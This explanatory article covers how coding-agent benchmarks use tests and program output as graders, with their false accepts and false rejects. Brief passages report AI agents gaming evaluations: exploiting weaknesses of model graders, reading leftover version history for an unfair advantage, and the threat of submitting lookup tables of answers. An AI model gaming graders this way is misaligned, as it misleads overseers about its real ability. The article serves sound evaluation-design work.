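# Programmatic graders for coding agents: how tests and program output decide success, and where they fail

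## What is a programmatic grader, and what makes a test suite an oracle?

A programmatic grader is code that checks the result of an AI system's work and returns pass, fail or a score without human review. Such graders grade much of the work of coding agents, which are language models with tools to read a codebase, edit its files, run commands and respond to the output. Developers use the grades to compare models, check that a new version is no worse than the old one, and provide a reward signal in training.

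Most graders for coding agents reuse an existing check, usually a software project's test suite. This makes grading easier to set up, but it introduces a particular kind of error, because the developers wrote those tests to protect their project from their own mistakes, not to judge someone else's solution.

### Tasks, attempts and outcomes

A task consists of a setup (the codebase or machine on which the agent works), a request in ordinary language, and a grader. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a login system that lets people in when they leave the password field empty. The agent has to fix this flaw. The core of the grader is two tests, one that tries to log in with an empty password and one that tries with a null value (which means no password at all). The system must refuse both attempts.

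An attempt, which Anthropic calls a "trial", is one run of an agent at a task. Language models vary from run to run, so evaluators usually make several attempts, and the score depends heavily on how they combine the results. Papers use the notation pass@k for the chance of at least one success in k attempts and pass^k for the chance that all k succeed. For an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, pass@3 is 98% and pass^3 is only about 42%.

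Two layers of software surround the model. The agent scaffold gives the model tools and returns their results to it. The evaluation harness sets up the task, starts the agent and then runs the grader. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together. The field is young, and the terms vary from paper to paper. Early in 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), still described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

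An attempt produces a transcript and an outcome. The transcript is the complete record of what the model wrote, the commands it issued and their results. The outcome is the final state of the environment. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may write "Your flight has been booked" in the transcript, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. For a coding agent, the outcome is mostly a patch, the set of changes it made to the codebase.

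Most programmatic graders check only the outcome. Someone who reports a bug wants it fixed and rarely cares which file the agent opened first. Anthropic's engineers also tried checking that an agent made certain tool calls in a certain order. They found this too rigid, since agents regularly reach a correct result in ways the task's designer had not anticipated.

The drawback is that an outcome can look right for the wrong reason. NIST's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* discusses how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST, has used AI tools to search transcripts for cheating in its own evaluations. Anthropic's staff also read transcripts to find out why an attempt failed. The transcript usually shows whether the agent made a real mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution.

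### The oracle problem

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected result. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) includes a problem that asks language models to write a function that adds up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the function must return 12, because programmers count positions from zero and so 5 and 7 are in even positions. A computer can run the function in an instant, but somebody had to read the description, work out that the answer should be 12 and write it down.

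Software testers call a source of correct results an "oracle". *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), defines an oracle as a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test, and traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. An oracle can be as simple as a list of expected results, or it can be a second program that generates them, which *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls a "reference program".

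Often no oracle is available. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called programs "non-testable" when nobody can determine the right output, or can do so only with unreasonable effort. One example is a program that computes a quantity nobody has computed before. In their survey, Barr and colleagues describe uneven progress in the field as a result. Researchers had spent nearly four decades automating the choice of test inputs, with much success, but generated inputs are of little use until something can judge the outputs. If no specification or earlier program can judge them, a person has to. Barr and colleagues call this effort the "human oracle cost", which covers both writing the oracle and evaluating what the tests produce.

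Coding agents face this problem because they turn a few paragraphs of loose prose into a program that has to behave correctly on inputs nobody listed. A grader can only compare the program's behaviour with a standard that someone set beforehand.

An established project's test suite is attractive because its developers have already written down thousands of expected results over the years, mainly to notice when a change broke something that used to work. This is regression testing, which assumes, as Barr and colleagues put it, that the previous version can serve as the oracle for existing functionality. Someone building a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, can reuse these tests as an oracle instead of writing new ones. But a developer who adds a test along with a bug fix has that particular fix in mind, down to the names of its functions and the wording of its error messages,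 so the test may reject another correct fix.

Coding benchmarks have differed over time partly in who wrote the tests that serve as the oracle. For HumanEval (2021), Chen and colleagues wrote all 164 Python problems by hand, because their models had trained on public code that already contained solutions to many existing exercises. The benchmark has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, or roughly 1,260 in all. OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each, though almost all models' scores on HumanEval fell once *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added more tests. *SWE-bench*, by Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), used existing tests instead. It took 2,294 tasks from real fixes in 12 Python projects, along with the tests that contributors had written, which gave it an average of about 120 tests per task. The best model they tried, Claude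 2, solved 1.96%. By about the end of 2025, the leading models scored above 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset screened by people, according to Anthropic. Benchmarks for command-line work also grew in scale, and *TerminalWorld* (2026) describes their progress from translating one sentence into one shell command to completing whole jobs in a live system. The best known of these, Terminal-Bench, has 89 hand-crafted tasks, each with its own test suite and an "oracle solution", according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). Here "oracle solution" means a reference solution, a known correct way to do the task, whereas software testers would call the test suite the oracle.

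### Code, models and people as graders

Running tests is only one way to grade. Anthropic distinguishes code-based, model-based and human graders. A model-based grader is a second language model that reads the work and scores it, usually against a written rubric.

| Grader | Cost | Repeatability | Typical blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Very low per attempt, once somebody has written the check | Same verdict on the same result, if the environment is stable | Any quality for which nobody wrote a check; valid answers in an unexpected form |
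| Model | Higher than code, far lower than an expert's time | Verdicts can change from one run to the next | Flaws that the rubric leaves out; work that exploits the judge's weaknesses |
| Human | High, and slow | Experts disagree, and reviewers tire | Faults that show only when the program runs; whatever the reviewer had no time to read |

Before HumanEval, researchers mostly graded a model's code by comparing its text with a reference solution, using exact match or a similarity score such as BLEU, which came from machine translation. Chen and colleagues objected that a correct program can look nothing like the reference. They also found that incorrect programs from their own model often got higher BLEU scores than correct ones. Tests avoid this problem by running the program and checking its behaviour.

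Text matching is still used where answers are short. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation of a feature that the company is now retiring, describes string checks for things like the name of a city, similarity scores for paragraphs, arbitrary Python code, and a language model as judge for open-ended answers "when code falls short". OpenAI warns that a model in training sometimes learns to exploit the weaknesses of the model that grades it, so that it gets high marks from the model grader but low marks from human experts. Anthropic similarly prefers deterministic code where possible, a model where necessary, and sparing use of people to validate the rest. For coding agents, this usually means tests for correctness and a model with a rubric for code quality.

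This seems the right default, but repeatability is easy to mistake for accuracy. A test suite with a wrong expectation fails the same correct solution every time. Averaging over more attempts reduces the effect of random variation but not of this error, so the narrow error bars make the score look more trustworthy than it is.

Sources also disagree somewhat about whether a grade should be all or nothing. On HumanEval and SWE-bench, a solution counts only if it passes every test. OpenAI recommends a smooth score for training, because a score that rises gradually can guide the optimiser, and Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components. Both recommendations are sensible when a half-finished job has some value. A partial security fix may have none, because a login system that passes nine tests out of ten may still let an intruder in.

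### False accepts and false rejects

A false accept occurs when the grader passes a wrong solution, and a false reject when it fails a correct one. Suppose the agent's patch for the login task refuses empty and null passwords but still accepts a single space, which the system later trims to nothing. Both tests pass although the hole is still open, which is a false accept. Anthropic's sketch also includes a check that the security log contains an event named "auth_blocked". If the request never mentioned that name, failing a patch that closes the hole completely but logs the event as "login_refused" would be a false reject.

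Many papers use "false positive" for a false accept and "false negative" for a false reject. Software testers often use "false positive" for the opposite error, an alarm over correct code, so "false accept" and "false reject" are less ambiguous.

Barr and colleagues formalize this. Let G be the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that is always right, and let D be the oracle we have. D is sound if everything it accepts is correct (D ⇒ G), which rules out false accepts. It is complete if it accepts everything that is correct (G ⇒ D), which rules out false rejects. Either property is easy to get alone, because a grader that fails every solution is sound and one that passes every solution is complete. In general, no test oracle has both. No one can consult G except in the most trivial cases, so every measurement of a grader's errors relies on a better but still fallible oracle, such as a larger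 set of tests or a careful expert.

When a solution must pass every test, adding a test can only shrink the set of solutions the grader accepts, which does not always make the grader better. A test that uses the single-space password removes false accepts without rejecting any correct patch. A test that requires a log entry to have a particular name, however, may reject correct patches and catch no wrong ones.

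Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. One could in principle test all 2^54 possible pairs of inputs, but at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, that would take more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence", and that confidence in a program has to come from looking at how it is built. The quotation is slightly overstated because, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes, trying every input does prove a function correct if the set of inputs is finite. This is practical only when the set is small, and hardly any requests to coding agents involve such programs. A grader that runs tests without examining the code samples a few inputs from an enormous space, so a pass means only that none of those inputs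 revealed a fault.

A failed test is weaker evidence of a bug in an agent's patch than in a multiplier. The correct product of two numbers is not in dispute, so a wrong product shows a bug in the circuit. When an agent's patch fails a borrowed test, the patch may have a bug, or the test may require behavior that wasn't in the request.

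## How is a task written so that a program can decide success?

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) calls a coding task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. No real task quite meets this standard, which requires a grader that is both sound and complete. Task authors get closer to it by keeping everything except the agent's work the same: the starting files, the machine, the wording of the request and the tests. Any difference between two agents' grades should then come from what they did.

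SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench use different task formats, and many newer benchmarks copy one or the other. A SWE-bench task ends in a patch to an existing project, while a Terminal-Bench task ends with a machine in some final state, such as having a server running or a trained model on disk.

### The parts of a task

| Part | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench (current format) |
|---|---|---|
| Request | `problem_statement`, the text of a bug report or feature request | `instruction.md`, written for the task |
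| Starting files | `repo` and `base_commit`, a project at a fixed point in its history | Whatever the `environment/` folder puts on the machine |
| Dependencies and container image | One environment for each release of the project | A recipe in `environment/`, usually a Dockerfile |
| Network rules | Left to whoever runs the benchmark | `task.toml` |
| Resource limits | Left to whoever runs the benchmark | `task.toml` |
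| Hidden tests | `test_patch`, plus two lists of test names | `tests/` |
| Reference solution | `patch`, the developers' own fix | `solution/solve.sh` |

A software project's history is a series of commits, or saved states of all its files. A SWE-bench task starts from the commit just before the developers fixed the problem. Jimenez and colleagues made their own copies of the 12 projects because owners can rewrite a project's history, and a task can't be used if its starting commit is gone.

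Old code also needs old libraries. Jimenez and colleagues found that a separate environment for each task took too much manual work, while a single environment for each project didn't suit its older versions. They settled on one environment for each release, and worked out the right Python version and packages from the project's installation guides. In 2024 they released a new evaluation harness that uses container images, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes. A container image is a packaged file system containing the project, its dependencies and the system tools they need. The harness can start any number of identical, isolated containers from it, so that nothing carries over from one attempt to the next. Anthropic found such carryover in some internal evaluations, where Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history that earlier attempts had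 left.

Whoever writes a Terminal-Bench task also writes its environment and sets limits on it. Terminal-Bench now ships through the Harbor framework, whose documentation page *Task Structure* has a sample settings file that gives the agent one processor, 2 GB of memory, 10 GB of disk and two minutes. The tests get a separate two minutes. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, who repaired the benchmark for its 2.1 release, describe a task as "a timed exam" in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026). They count these limits among the task's parts because an agent that fails under one time or memory budget may pass under a larger one.

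Tasks restrict network access because an agent with open internet access may find the published fix, and tests that download a package will break when somebody changes or removes it. Harbor's *Network Policy* lets the task author choose full access, no access or a list of permitted hosts, separately for the agent and the tests. In its example, the agent can reach only Python's package index and OpenAI's API, and the tests run offline. The agent often can't be cut off completely, because the scaffold has to reach the model, which usually runs on its developer's servers.

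### Wording the request

SWE-bench uses requests that users wrote for a project's developers, with no grader in mind. Terminal-Bench's task writers write theirs for the benchmark and can match them to the tests. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026), which draws on experience reviewing such tasks, advises that a task should describe the end state, leave the method to the agent, and be short, because every extra word can add an ambiguity or a requirement that the tests don't check. The text must still be specific enough that anyone who does what it describes will pass.

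Tests should check the result, not the implementation. Bercovich reviewed a task about setting Linux file permissions so that only certain users could perform certain operations. One group of tests tried the operations as different users, and another inspected the permission settings directly. If different settings can achieve the same goal, the second group will reject some correct answers.

Task writers overlook mismatches between the request and the tests because they already know the answer. In one example that Anthropic mentions from an audit of Terminal-Bench, the request asks for a script without naming a file path, but the tests look for it at one particular path. In another Terminal-Bench task, query-optimize, the tests required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, but the request did not mention this until Buchanan and colleagues added it.

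SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, uses longer task descriptions to avoid this problem. Each one adds a list of requirements and an "interface" section that describes new functions or classes. But a long specification can give away the solution, and Dan and colleagues found that overlong requirement lists often transcribed the reference solution. Their engineers applied a rule that seems a good compromise. The request must state any behaviour that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the reference solution produces it. The rule takes a lot of work to apply because somebody has to compare the request with every hidden test.

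### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench takes its hidden tests and reference solution from the same pull request, or proposed set of changes. A script puts changes to files with a word such as "test" or "testing" in their path into the hidden tests, and all other changes into the reference solution.

Jimenez and colleagues then ran the affected test files twice with the hidden tests in place, once on the old code and once after applying the reference solution. Comparing the two runs gives two lists.

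- `FAIL_TO_PASS` holds the tests that failed on the old code and passed after the fix. They check whether a patch solves the reported problem.
- `PASS_TO_PASS` holds the tests that passed both times. They check whether a patch has broken something that used to work.

The grader ignores tests that failed both before and after the reference solution was applied, and tests that the solution broke. A candidate task needs at least one fail-to-pass test to enter the benchmark. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

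The second list covers less than its name suggests, because the grader runs only the tests in the files that the hidden tests touch (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). If a patch breaks a part of the project whose tests are in other files, the grader won't detect the failure.

With the lists in hand, a current SWE-bench-style grader works as follows.

1. Take the agent's patch, meaning the difference between the files as the agent left them and the starting commit.
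2. Apply the patch to a fresh copy of the starting commit, in the task's environment. If it doesn't apply, the attempt fails.
3. Restore the test files, so that any changes the agent made to them disappear.
4. Add the hidden tests.
5. Run the test files and save the output as a log.
6. Parse the log into a table that gives each test's name and its status, pass or fail.
7. Look up every test on the two lists. If all of them passed, the task counts as resolved. A test that is missing from the log counts as failed.

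A patch resolves a task exactly when all of the task's fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests pass. The resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved.

Several of these steps have changed since 2023. At that time, models had to write the patch as text in a strict format, and they often got the format wrong. Only about 43% of Claude 2's patches could be applied, even though the harness tried to repair the faulty ones. Agents now edit the files directly, and the harness computes the patch from their edits.

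The third step is also newer. Jimenez and colleagues added the hidden tests first and applied the model's patch on top, so a patch that edited the same test files could conflict with the hidden tests or alter them. This can happen without cheating, because a conscientious developer who fixes a bug also updates the tests. Dan and colleagues restore the test files first and grade in a clean container. Before they did so, agents' edits to snapshots (files of stored expected output) had prevented the hidden tests from being added in 44 runs.

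Every testing tool prints its results differently, so SWE-bench needed several log parsers, each written for particular projects. Dan and colleagues found that their parser for Jest, a JavaScript testing tool, assigned some tests to the wrong file and lost some failures, which affected 47 tasks. The parser also cut off test names at the first parenthesis.

*SWE-Factory* (2025), a system for building such tasks automatically, uses the exit code instead of parsing the test log. Every program returns this number when it ends, and zero means success. The resulting grades matched manual inspection in every case. But one exit code covers the whole run, so the script must run only the tests that should decide success. Otherwise an unrelated failure will cause a correct patch to be rejected, whereas a grader that parses the log can ignore that failure.

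### How Terminal-Bench grades a machine

Terminal-Bench grades each task with a script rather than a list of test names. After the agent finishes, the harness copies the `tests/` folder into the container and runs `test.sh`, which must write a number to a file. Harbor's sample script runs the Python testing tool pytest, then writes 1 if the exit code is zero and 0 otherwise. In the original format, according to Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench*, a parser in the benchmark's own code turned the test output into a grade. Moving this step into the task lets the task's author decide what the grade means. The new format also keeps the tests outside the environment folder, because authors had sometimes copied them into the container image by accident.

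A script can check almost anything about a machine, but the check may take some ingenuity. In a task Bercovich wrote, the agent must install Windows XP in a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), create an account called tb-admin and leave the system running at the login screen. The tests search the virtual disk for the fingerprints of 12 specific Windows files. They also take a screenshot, which must be at least 85% similar to a reference image of the login screen. Finally, they check for the account's picture, which is on the disk only if the setup scripts ran during installation.

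It would be hard to pass all of these checks without installing Windows, though none of them proves that Windows works. The agent had two hours because the installation alone takes 30 to 60 minutes. The first official version of the benchmark left the task out because it took too long to run.

Some results vary even when the agent does everything right. Another of Bercovich's tasks involves word2vec, a method that represents words as lists of numbers, so that "queen" minus "woman" plus "man" should land near "king". In 25 runs, "king" ranked anywhere from first to fortieth among the nearest words. Bercovich never found a satisfactory test. One that requires first place would reject sound work, and one that accepts the top 75 might pass a poor model.

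### A worked example

Suppose a small program, `countlines`, prints the number of lines in a text file by counting newlines. These are the invisible characters that end a line, and programmers write them as `\n`. The file `a\nb` has two lines but only one newline, so the program prints 1. The request is a user's report that the program "gives one line too few when the last line has no newline at the end".

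The hidden tests run the program on two files and compare the printed number with the expected one.

- `a\nb` must give 2. The old program prints 1, so this is a fail-to-pass test.
- `a\nb\n` must give 2. The old program already prints 2, so this is a pass-to-pass test.

The table shows the results for four patches and for an attempt that changes nothing. The grader has no test for an empty file, for which the right answer is 0.

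| Attempt | `a\nb` | `a\nb\n` | Empty file (untested) | Grade | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 2 | 0 | Fail | No |
| A: adds 1 if the file has text and no final newline | 2 | 2 | 0 | Pass | Yes |
| B: always adds 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Fail | No |
| C: adds 1 whenever the final newline is missing | 2 | 2 | 1 | Pass | No |
| D: same behaviour as A, but the tests import an unnamed function | No result | No result | 0 | Fail | Yes |

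The grader grades patches A and B correctly. Patch B fixes the reported problem but miscounts every file that ends with a newline, and the pass-to-pass test catches that error.

Patch C is a false accept. An empty file has no final newline either, so the patched program reports one line for it, while the old program correctly reported zero. A third test with an empty file would catch this new bug. The test would be fair even though the request doesn't mention empty files, because it only requires the program to keep doing what it did before.

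Patch D is a false reject under a different version of the tests. Suppose the developers' own fix moved the counting into a new function called `count_text_lines`, and their test file imports this function instead of running the program. The agent couldn't have known the name. Python stops with an error at the import, so neither test runs, and the grader counts both as failed. Patch A would fail the same way, as would any patch that didn't happen to use that name.

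### The reference solution must pass and an empty patch must fail

Before relying on a grader, people should try it on two attempts whose correct grades they already know. The reference solution must pass, and an empty patch, which changes nothing, must fail. If the reference solution fails, the task may be impossible in its environment or the grader may be faulty. If the empty patch passes, the tests don't check for the requested change. Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, a guide to writing Terminal-Bench tasks, requires both checks and calls them the "Oracle check" and the "NOP check" (for "no operation"). All 642 tasks in Dan and colleagues' release meet both conditions.

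These checks take little compute, and they can find faults that careful readers miss. Human annotators had screened all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but *TDD-Bench Verified* (2024) dropped 44 of them after running the tests in its own harness, because the tests did not go from fail to pass as expected or did not execute any of the reference fix. It dropped seven more because it could not recreate their environments.

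SWE-bench gets its reference solutions from the developers, but for other tasks somebody has to write them. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* describes training tasks that were generated by a language model and have no reference solutions, because producing reliably correct code was too difficult without human verification. Without a reference solution, nobody can run the first check, so an impossible task looks the same as a hard one.

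A reference solution can also pass because its author used knowledge that an agent wouldn't have. Bercovich therefore wants the solution to run commands that investigate the problem before it applies a fix, as an agent would. If the script applies the fix without investigating, the task may depend on a fact that an agent can't find in the request or on the machine.

A bad grader can still meet both conditions, because they cover only two of the many patches an agent might submit. A grader that accepts any non-empty patch would meet them, and so would one that accepts only the exact text of the reference solution.

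The tests that rejected patch D meet them too. The reference solution defines `count_text_lines` and passes, while the unchanged program lacks it and fails. But that failure comes from the import error, before any test checks how the program counts lines. *SWE-Factory* calls this pattern "error2pass" and considers such tasks unsuitable for benchmarks because they can make models look weaker than they are. The import error also distorts the lists. Neither test can run on the old code, so both would be listed as fail-to-pass, leaving the other list empty.

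Jimenez and colleagues tried to screen out these cases by removing every task whose log from before the fix contained one of the two errors that Python typically raises when a name doesn't exist. This filter would have caught the line counter's second set of tests, but it can't catch an unstated requirement that raises neither error.

OpenAI gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that the library ignored a setting called `copy`. The hidden test requires the library to warn that the setting is deprecated, in the exact words the developers agreed on while discussing their fix. The test runs on the old code and fails, as it should, and the developers' fix passes it. An agent that has only the user's report has almost no chance of passing, because it can't see the discussion where the wording was agreed.

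### Binary, partial and weighted scores

SWE-bench's all-or-nothing rule groups very different failures together. Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the files it needed to edit and sorted 1,078 of the resulting patches into six outcomes.

| Fail-to-pass tests | Pass-to-pass tests | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| All pass | All pass (resolved) | 110 |
| All pass | Some or all fail | 26 |
| Some pass | All pass | 15 |
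| Some pass | Some or all fail | 20 |
| None pass | All pass | 471 |
| None pass | Some or all fail | 436 |

The last five rows all get the same binary score, but they are different problems for someone trying to improve an agent. Of these patches, 26 solved the reported problem but broke something else, and 471 had no effect that the tests could detect.

An alternative, scoring the share of tests that pass, works badly with SWE-bench's lists. On the median task, only one of the 52 tests represents the request, so it contributes less than 2% of the score. An agent that does nothing passes the other 51 and scores 98%, while an agent that solves the problem but breaks two other tests scores 96%. The share depends on how many tests the developers happened to write for each part of the project, which has little to do with how much each part matters to the person who made the request.

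Weights can correct for this. If the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass lists each count for half, doing nothing on the median task scores 50%. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* attaches adjustable weights to the tests in its generated tasks, and Harbor lets a test script report any number or several measurements. Anthropic also describes requiring the combined score to reach a threshold, and hybrids of weighted and binary scoring. A hybrid could require every pass-to-pass test to pass and give partial credit only for the fail-to-pass tests, so that doing nothing scores zero. Somebody has to choose the weights, though, and can't tell from the test results whether the choice was good.

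Harbor's format lets an author split a long job into steps, each with its own instruction and tests, when the parts are useful separately (Harbor, *Overview*). Bercovich would also like graded scores for attempts that run out of time, to show how the quality of the work rises as agents get more time.

The line counter shows how partial credit can go wrong. With equal weights, the unchanged program and patch B, which always adds 1, each pass one of the two tests and score 50%. But a user would be better off with the unchanged program, because it miscounts only files that lack a final newline, while patch B miscounts all the others, which are nearly all the files people will give to the program. Giving more weight to the fail-to-pass test, because it represents the request, makes matters worse. If that test counts for three quarters of the score, patch B scores 75% and the unchanged program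 25%.

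## Where do ready-made oracles come from?

The line counter needed only a few expected results, which anyone can work out by counting. Real software needs hundreds or thousands, and benchmark builders usually get them from one of four sources.

| Source | What the grader checks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tests merged with a past fix | Whether the patched code passes the developers' own tests | Rebuilding old environments and discarding unusable tasks |
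| A working program's output | Whether a new program behaves the same way on the same inputs | Generating inputs and removing unreliable tests |
| Conformance suites and rival implementations | Whether the program follows a public standard, or agrees with another program that does | Low where they exist, but few kinds of software have them |
| Hand-written checks of the final state | Whether the machine has the properties that the task's author listed | An expert's time on every task |

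### Tests merged with a past fix

On GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, users report bugs and ask for features by opening an "issue". A developer responds with a pull request and often cites the issue in its description, as in "fixes #1234". A script can use these references to match issues with the changes that resolved them.

For SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed at least one test file, then filtered these further by running the tests before and after each fix. This left 2,294 tasks, or about one pull request in 40.

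Mining favours projects whose developers link their fixes to issues and write tests for them. The web framework Django supplied 850 of SWE-bench's tasks and the algebra library SymPy 386, according to Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*. Together they make up more than half of the benchmark, so a score depends largely on performance on these two projects. The method also works for other programming languages, and SWE-bench's *multilingual leaderboard* covers 300 tasks in nine of them.

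Benchmark builders don't have to write these tests, but each test was written for one particular fix. It only has to fail if somebody later undoes that fix, and it isn't the only check, because another developer usually reads the code before merging it. A benchmark has no such reviewer and runs the test on hundreds of patches that its author never imagined.

Some benchmarks use a project's whole test suite instead. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example, Commit0, which deletes the bodies of all functions and classes in 54 Python libraries. The agent has to fill them in, and its score is the share of the original tests that pass. Most of these are unit tests, which call individual functions directly, so a sensible redesign that changed the functions' names or arguments would fail.

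This makes borrowed tests a poor fit for tasks where the agent designs the program itself. Of the 200 projects that Yang and colleagues chose for their benchmark, 59 had no tests, and the others had mostly or only unit tests.

### A working program's output

If a program already exists, it can serve as the oracle for a copy of itself. The grader runs both on the same input and compares the results. Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecFirst*, write this as a formula. Let B be the original program and B′ the agent's version. Each test consists of command-line arguments a, an input stream s and the recorded output B(a, s). The score is the share of tests for which

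B′(a, s) = B(a, s).

The usual obstacle to generated tests is working out the right answer for each input. Here the original program supplies those answers, so software can generate tests by the thousand. The grader also doesn't inspect the code, so the agent can choose its own language, algorithms and file structure.

The research group Epoch AI developed *MirrorCode* with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In it, agents rebuild 25 command-line programs, ranging from small Unix utilities to language interpreters. The agent can run the original program any number of times but can't read its code. It also gets the documentation and a set of example tests.

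Epoch AI took hundreds or thousands of tests for each program from the program's own test suite, from real-world data and from inputs that a language model helped to generate. To pass a test, the new program must print exactly what the original printed, on both standard output and standard error. Agents can run the visible tests while they work. Epoch AI holds back 34% of the tests on average, because an agent that could see them all could submit a lookup table of the right answers.

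A task counts as solved only if every test passes. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing on one unusual case in a command that edits date annotations. Epoch AI calls this "near-perfect", which seems fair, but the task still counts as unsolved under the benchmark's rule.

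### How ProgramBench generates its tests

ProgramBench applies the same idea to 200 open-source programs, including the video tool FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter. Each program has between 224 and 14,645 tests, with a median of 770. The total of 248,853 is too many to write by hand, so Yang and colleagues had an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 write most of them.

1. **Build the program.** The agent compiles the project from its source code and saves the commands that worked.
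2. **Probe it.** The agent reads the code, the documentation and any existing tests, and runs the program on many different inputs.
3. **Record its behaviour.** The agent turns what it saw into tests of the program's output, its exit code or the files it creates. It also adopts existing tests of this kind, which make up about a fifth of the total.
4. **Measure line coverage.** This is the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. The agent looks for lines that no test reaches and writes new tests to reach them.
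5. **Flag weak assertions.** An assertion is the statement in a test that says what must be true. A linter, a program that searches code for suspicious patterns, applies 21 rules to the assertions. The agent revises every test that the linter flags or that the original program fails.
6. **Discard what is still unreliable.** Yang and colleagues run each test several times on the original program, and also on a dummy program that does none of the work. They drop any test that the original doesn't pass every time and any that the dummy passes.

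Much of the suites' size comes from the fourth step. A single request for a comprehensive suite produced an average of 28 tests per program, and six narrower requests produced an average of 52. When the agent could see which lines its tests had missed, the median was 750.

On a sample of 100 projects, the generated tests covered 80% of the lines on average, compared with 57% for the developers' own tests. On 12 projects with a dedicated suite for the whole program's behaviour, however, the generated tests averaged 62% and the developers' tests 66%. In four of those projects, the generated tests were more than ten percentage points behind. For FFmpeg, they covered only 47% of the lines.

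Coverage also doesn't measure whether a test checks anything. One generated test ran a program with the option `--help` and required only an exit code of zero, so any program that ends without an error passes, even if it prints no help. Another accepted either of two outputs, although the original program only ever gives one. The dummy program passed 18.5% of the tests on average without the linter and the feedback from test runs, and 3.7% with them. The final step then removed the tests it still passed. Four leading models scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the stricter tests, but their ranking stayed the same.

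The linter's rules are rough. One test that Yang and colleagues present as a good example compresses a file with zstd, damages one byte and requires zstd's integrity check to report an error. The rules count the test's assertions as weak because they check only exit codes, but a program would have a hard time passing without detecting the damage.

For each program, Yang and colleagues used one agent run to build it, another to write the tests and a third to remove implementation details from the documentation. They capped each run at $3, so model fees were at most $9 per program and $1,800 for all 200.

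### When exact matching works

Exact matching suits programs whose output follows entirely from their input, such as a tool that computes a checksum or converts a file from one format to another. It can reject a correct program when more than one output is acceptable.

Timestamps are the simplest case. A program that prints the current time gives different output on every run, so the benchmark builder can find the test by running it repeatedly, then drop it. The runs have to be far enough apart for the output to change. If the program prints only the date, a test can pass all afternoon and fail the next morning. The builder can avoid the problem by setting the container's clock to a fixed time or by removing dates from both outputs before comparing them.

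Ordering and floating-point numbers are harder, because an output can be arbitrary and still be the same every time. Many programs store records in a hash table, which may return them in an order that depends on the table's implementation. Computers also round the results of floating-point arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the last digit. In the usual format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A program that always adds in the first order will pass a test made from its own output on every run, but a rebuilt version that adds in the second order will fail it.

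A grader can sort the output lines before comparing them or allow a small numerical difference, but then it will miss a program that sorts wrongly or loses precision. The eighth decimal may be irrelevant in one program and vital in another that computes a satellite's path, so Yang and colleagues looked for programs at risk instead of judging which details matter. They found five among the 200, including the molecular simulator GROMACS, but none of the tests for these five depended on such details.

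Many ProgramBench tests are looser than the formula above. One for the database DuckDB loads a table with two people, selects those with a value above 150, and checks only that "Bob" appears in the output and "Alice" doesn't. A rebuilt version could format the table differently and still pass. MirrorCode, by contrast, compares everything the program prints.

When a program is its own oracle, its undocumented quirks also count as correct, including its bugs. Suppose the original were the unrepaired `countlines`, which reports one line for the two-line file `a\nb`. The grader would require the answer 1, and a version that counted properly would fail. That is reasonable if the job is to replace a program that other software depends on, since that software may depend on the bug too. But passing is little evidence that the new program is any good.

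### Why access to the original makes strict matching fairer

An agent working on the scikit-learn task from SWE-bench could not learn the exact wording of the warning that the tests required. A ProgramBench agent that needed such a message could run the original program and copy it. Yang and colleagues defend strict tests on the grounds that the agent can discover any behaviour a test expects by running the same command as the test.

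But the agent first has to think of the command. The test writer had read the source code and knew which unusual inputs produced interesting behavior, while the agent has only the documentation and its own experiments. In principle, a program could behave normally except when it receives one secret word, and no reasonable amount of probing would reveal it. Yang and colleagues audited their tests and found none that used an option or subcommand missing from the documentation. They seem to have missed at least one case, because the tests for seqtk, a tool for processing DNA sequences, use two subcommands that the agent's documentation doesn't mention.

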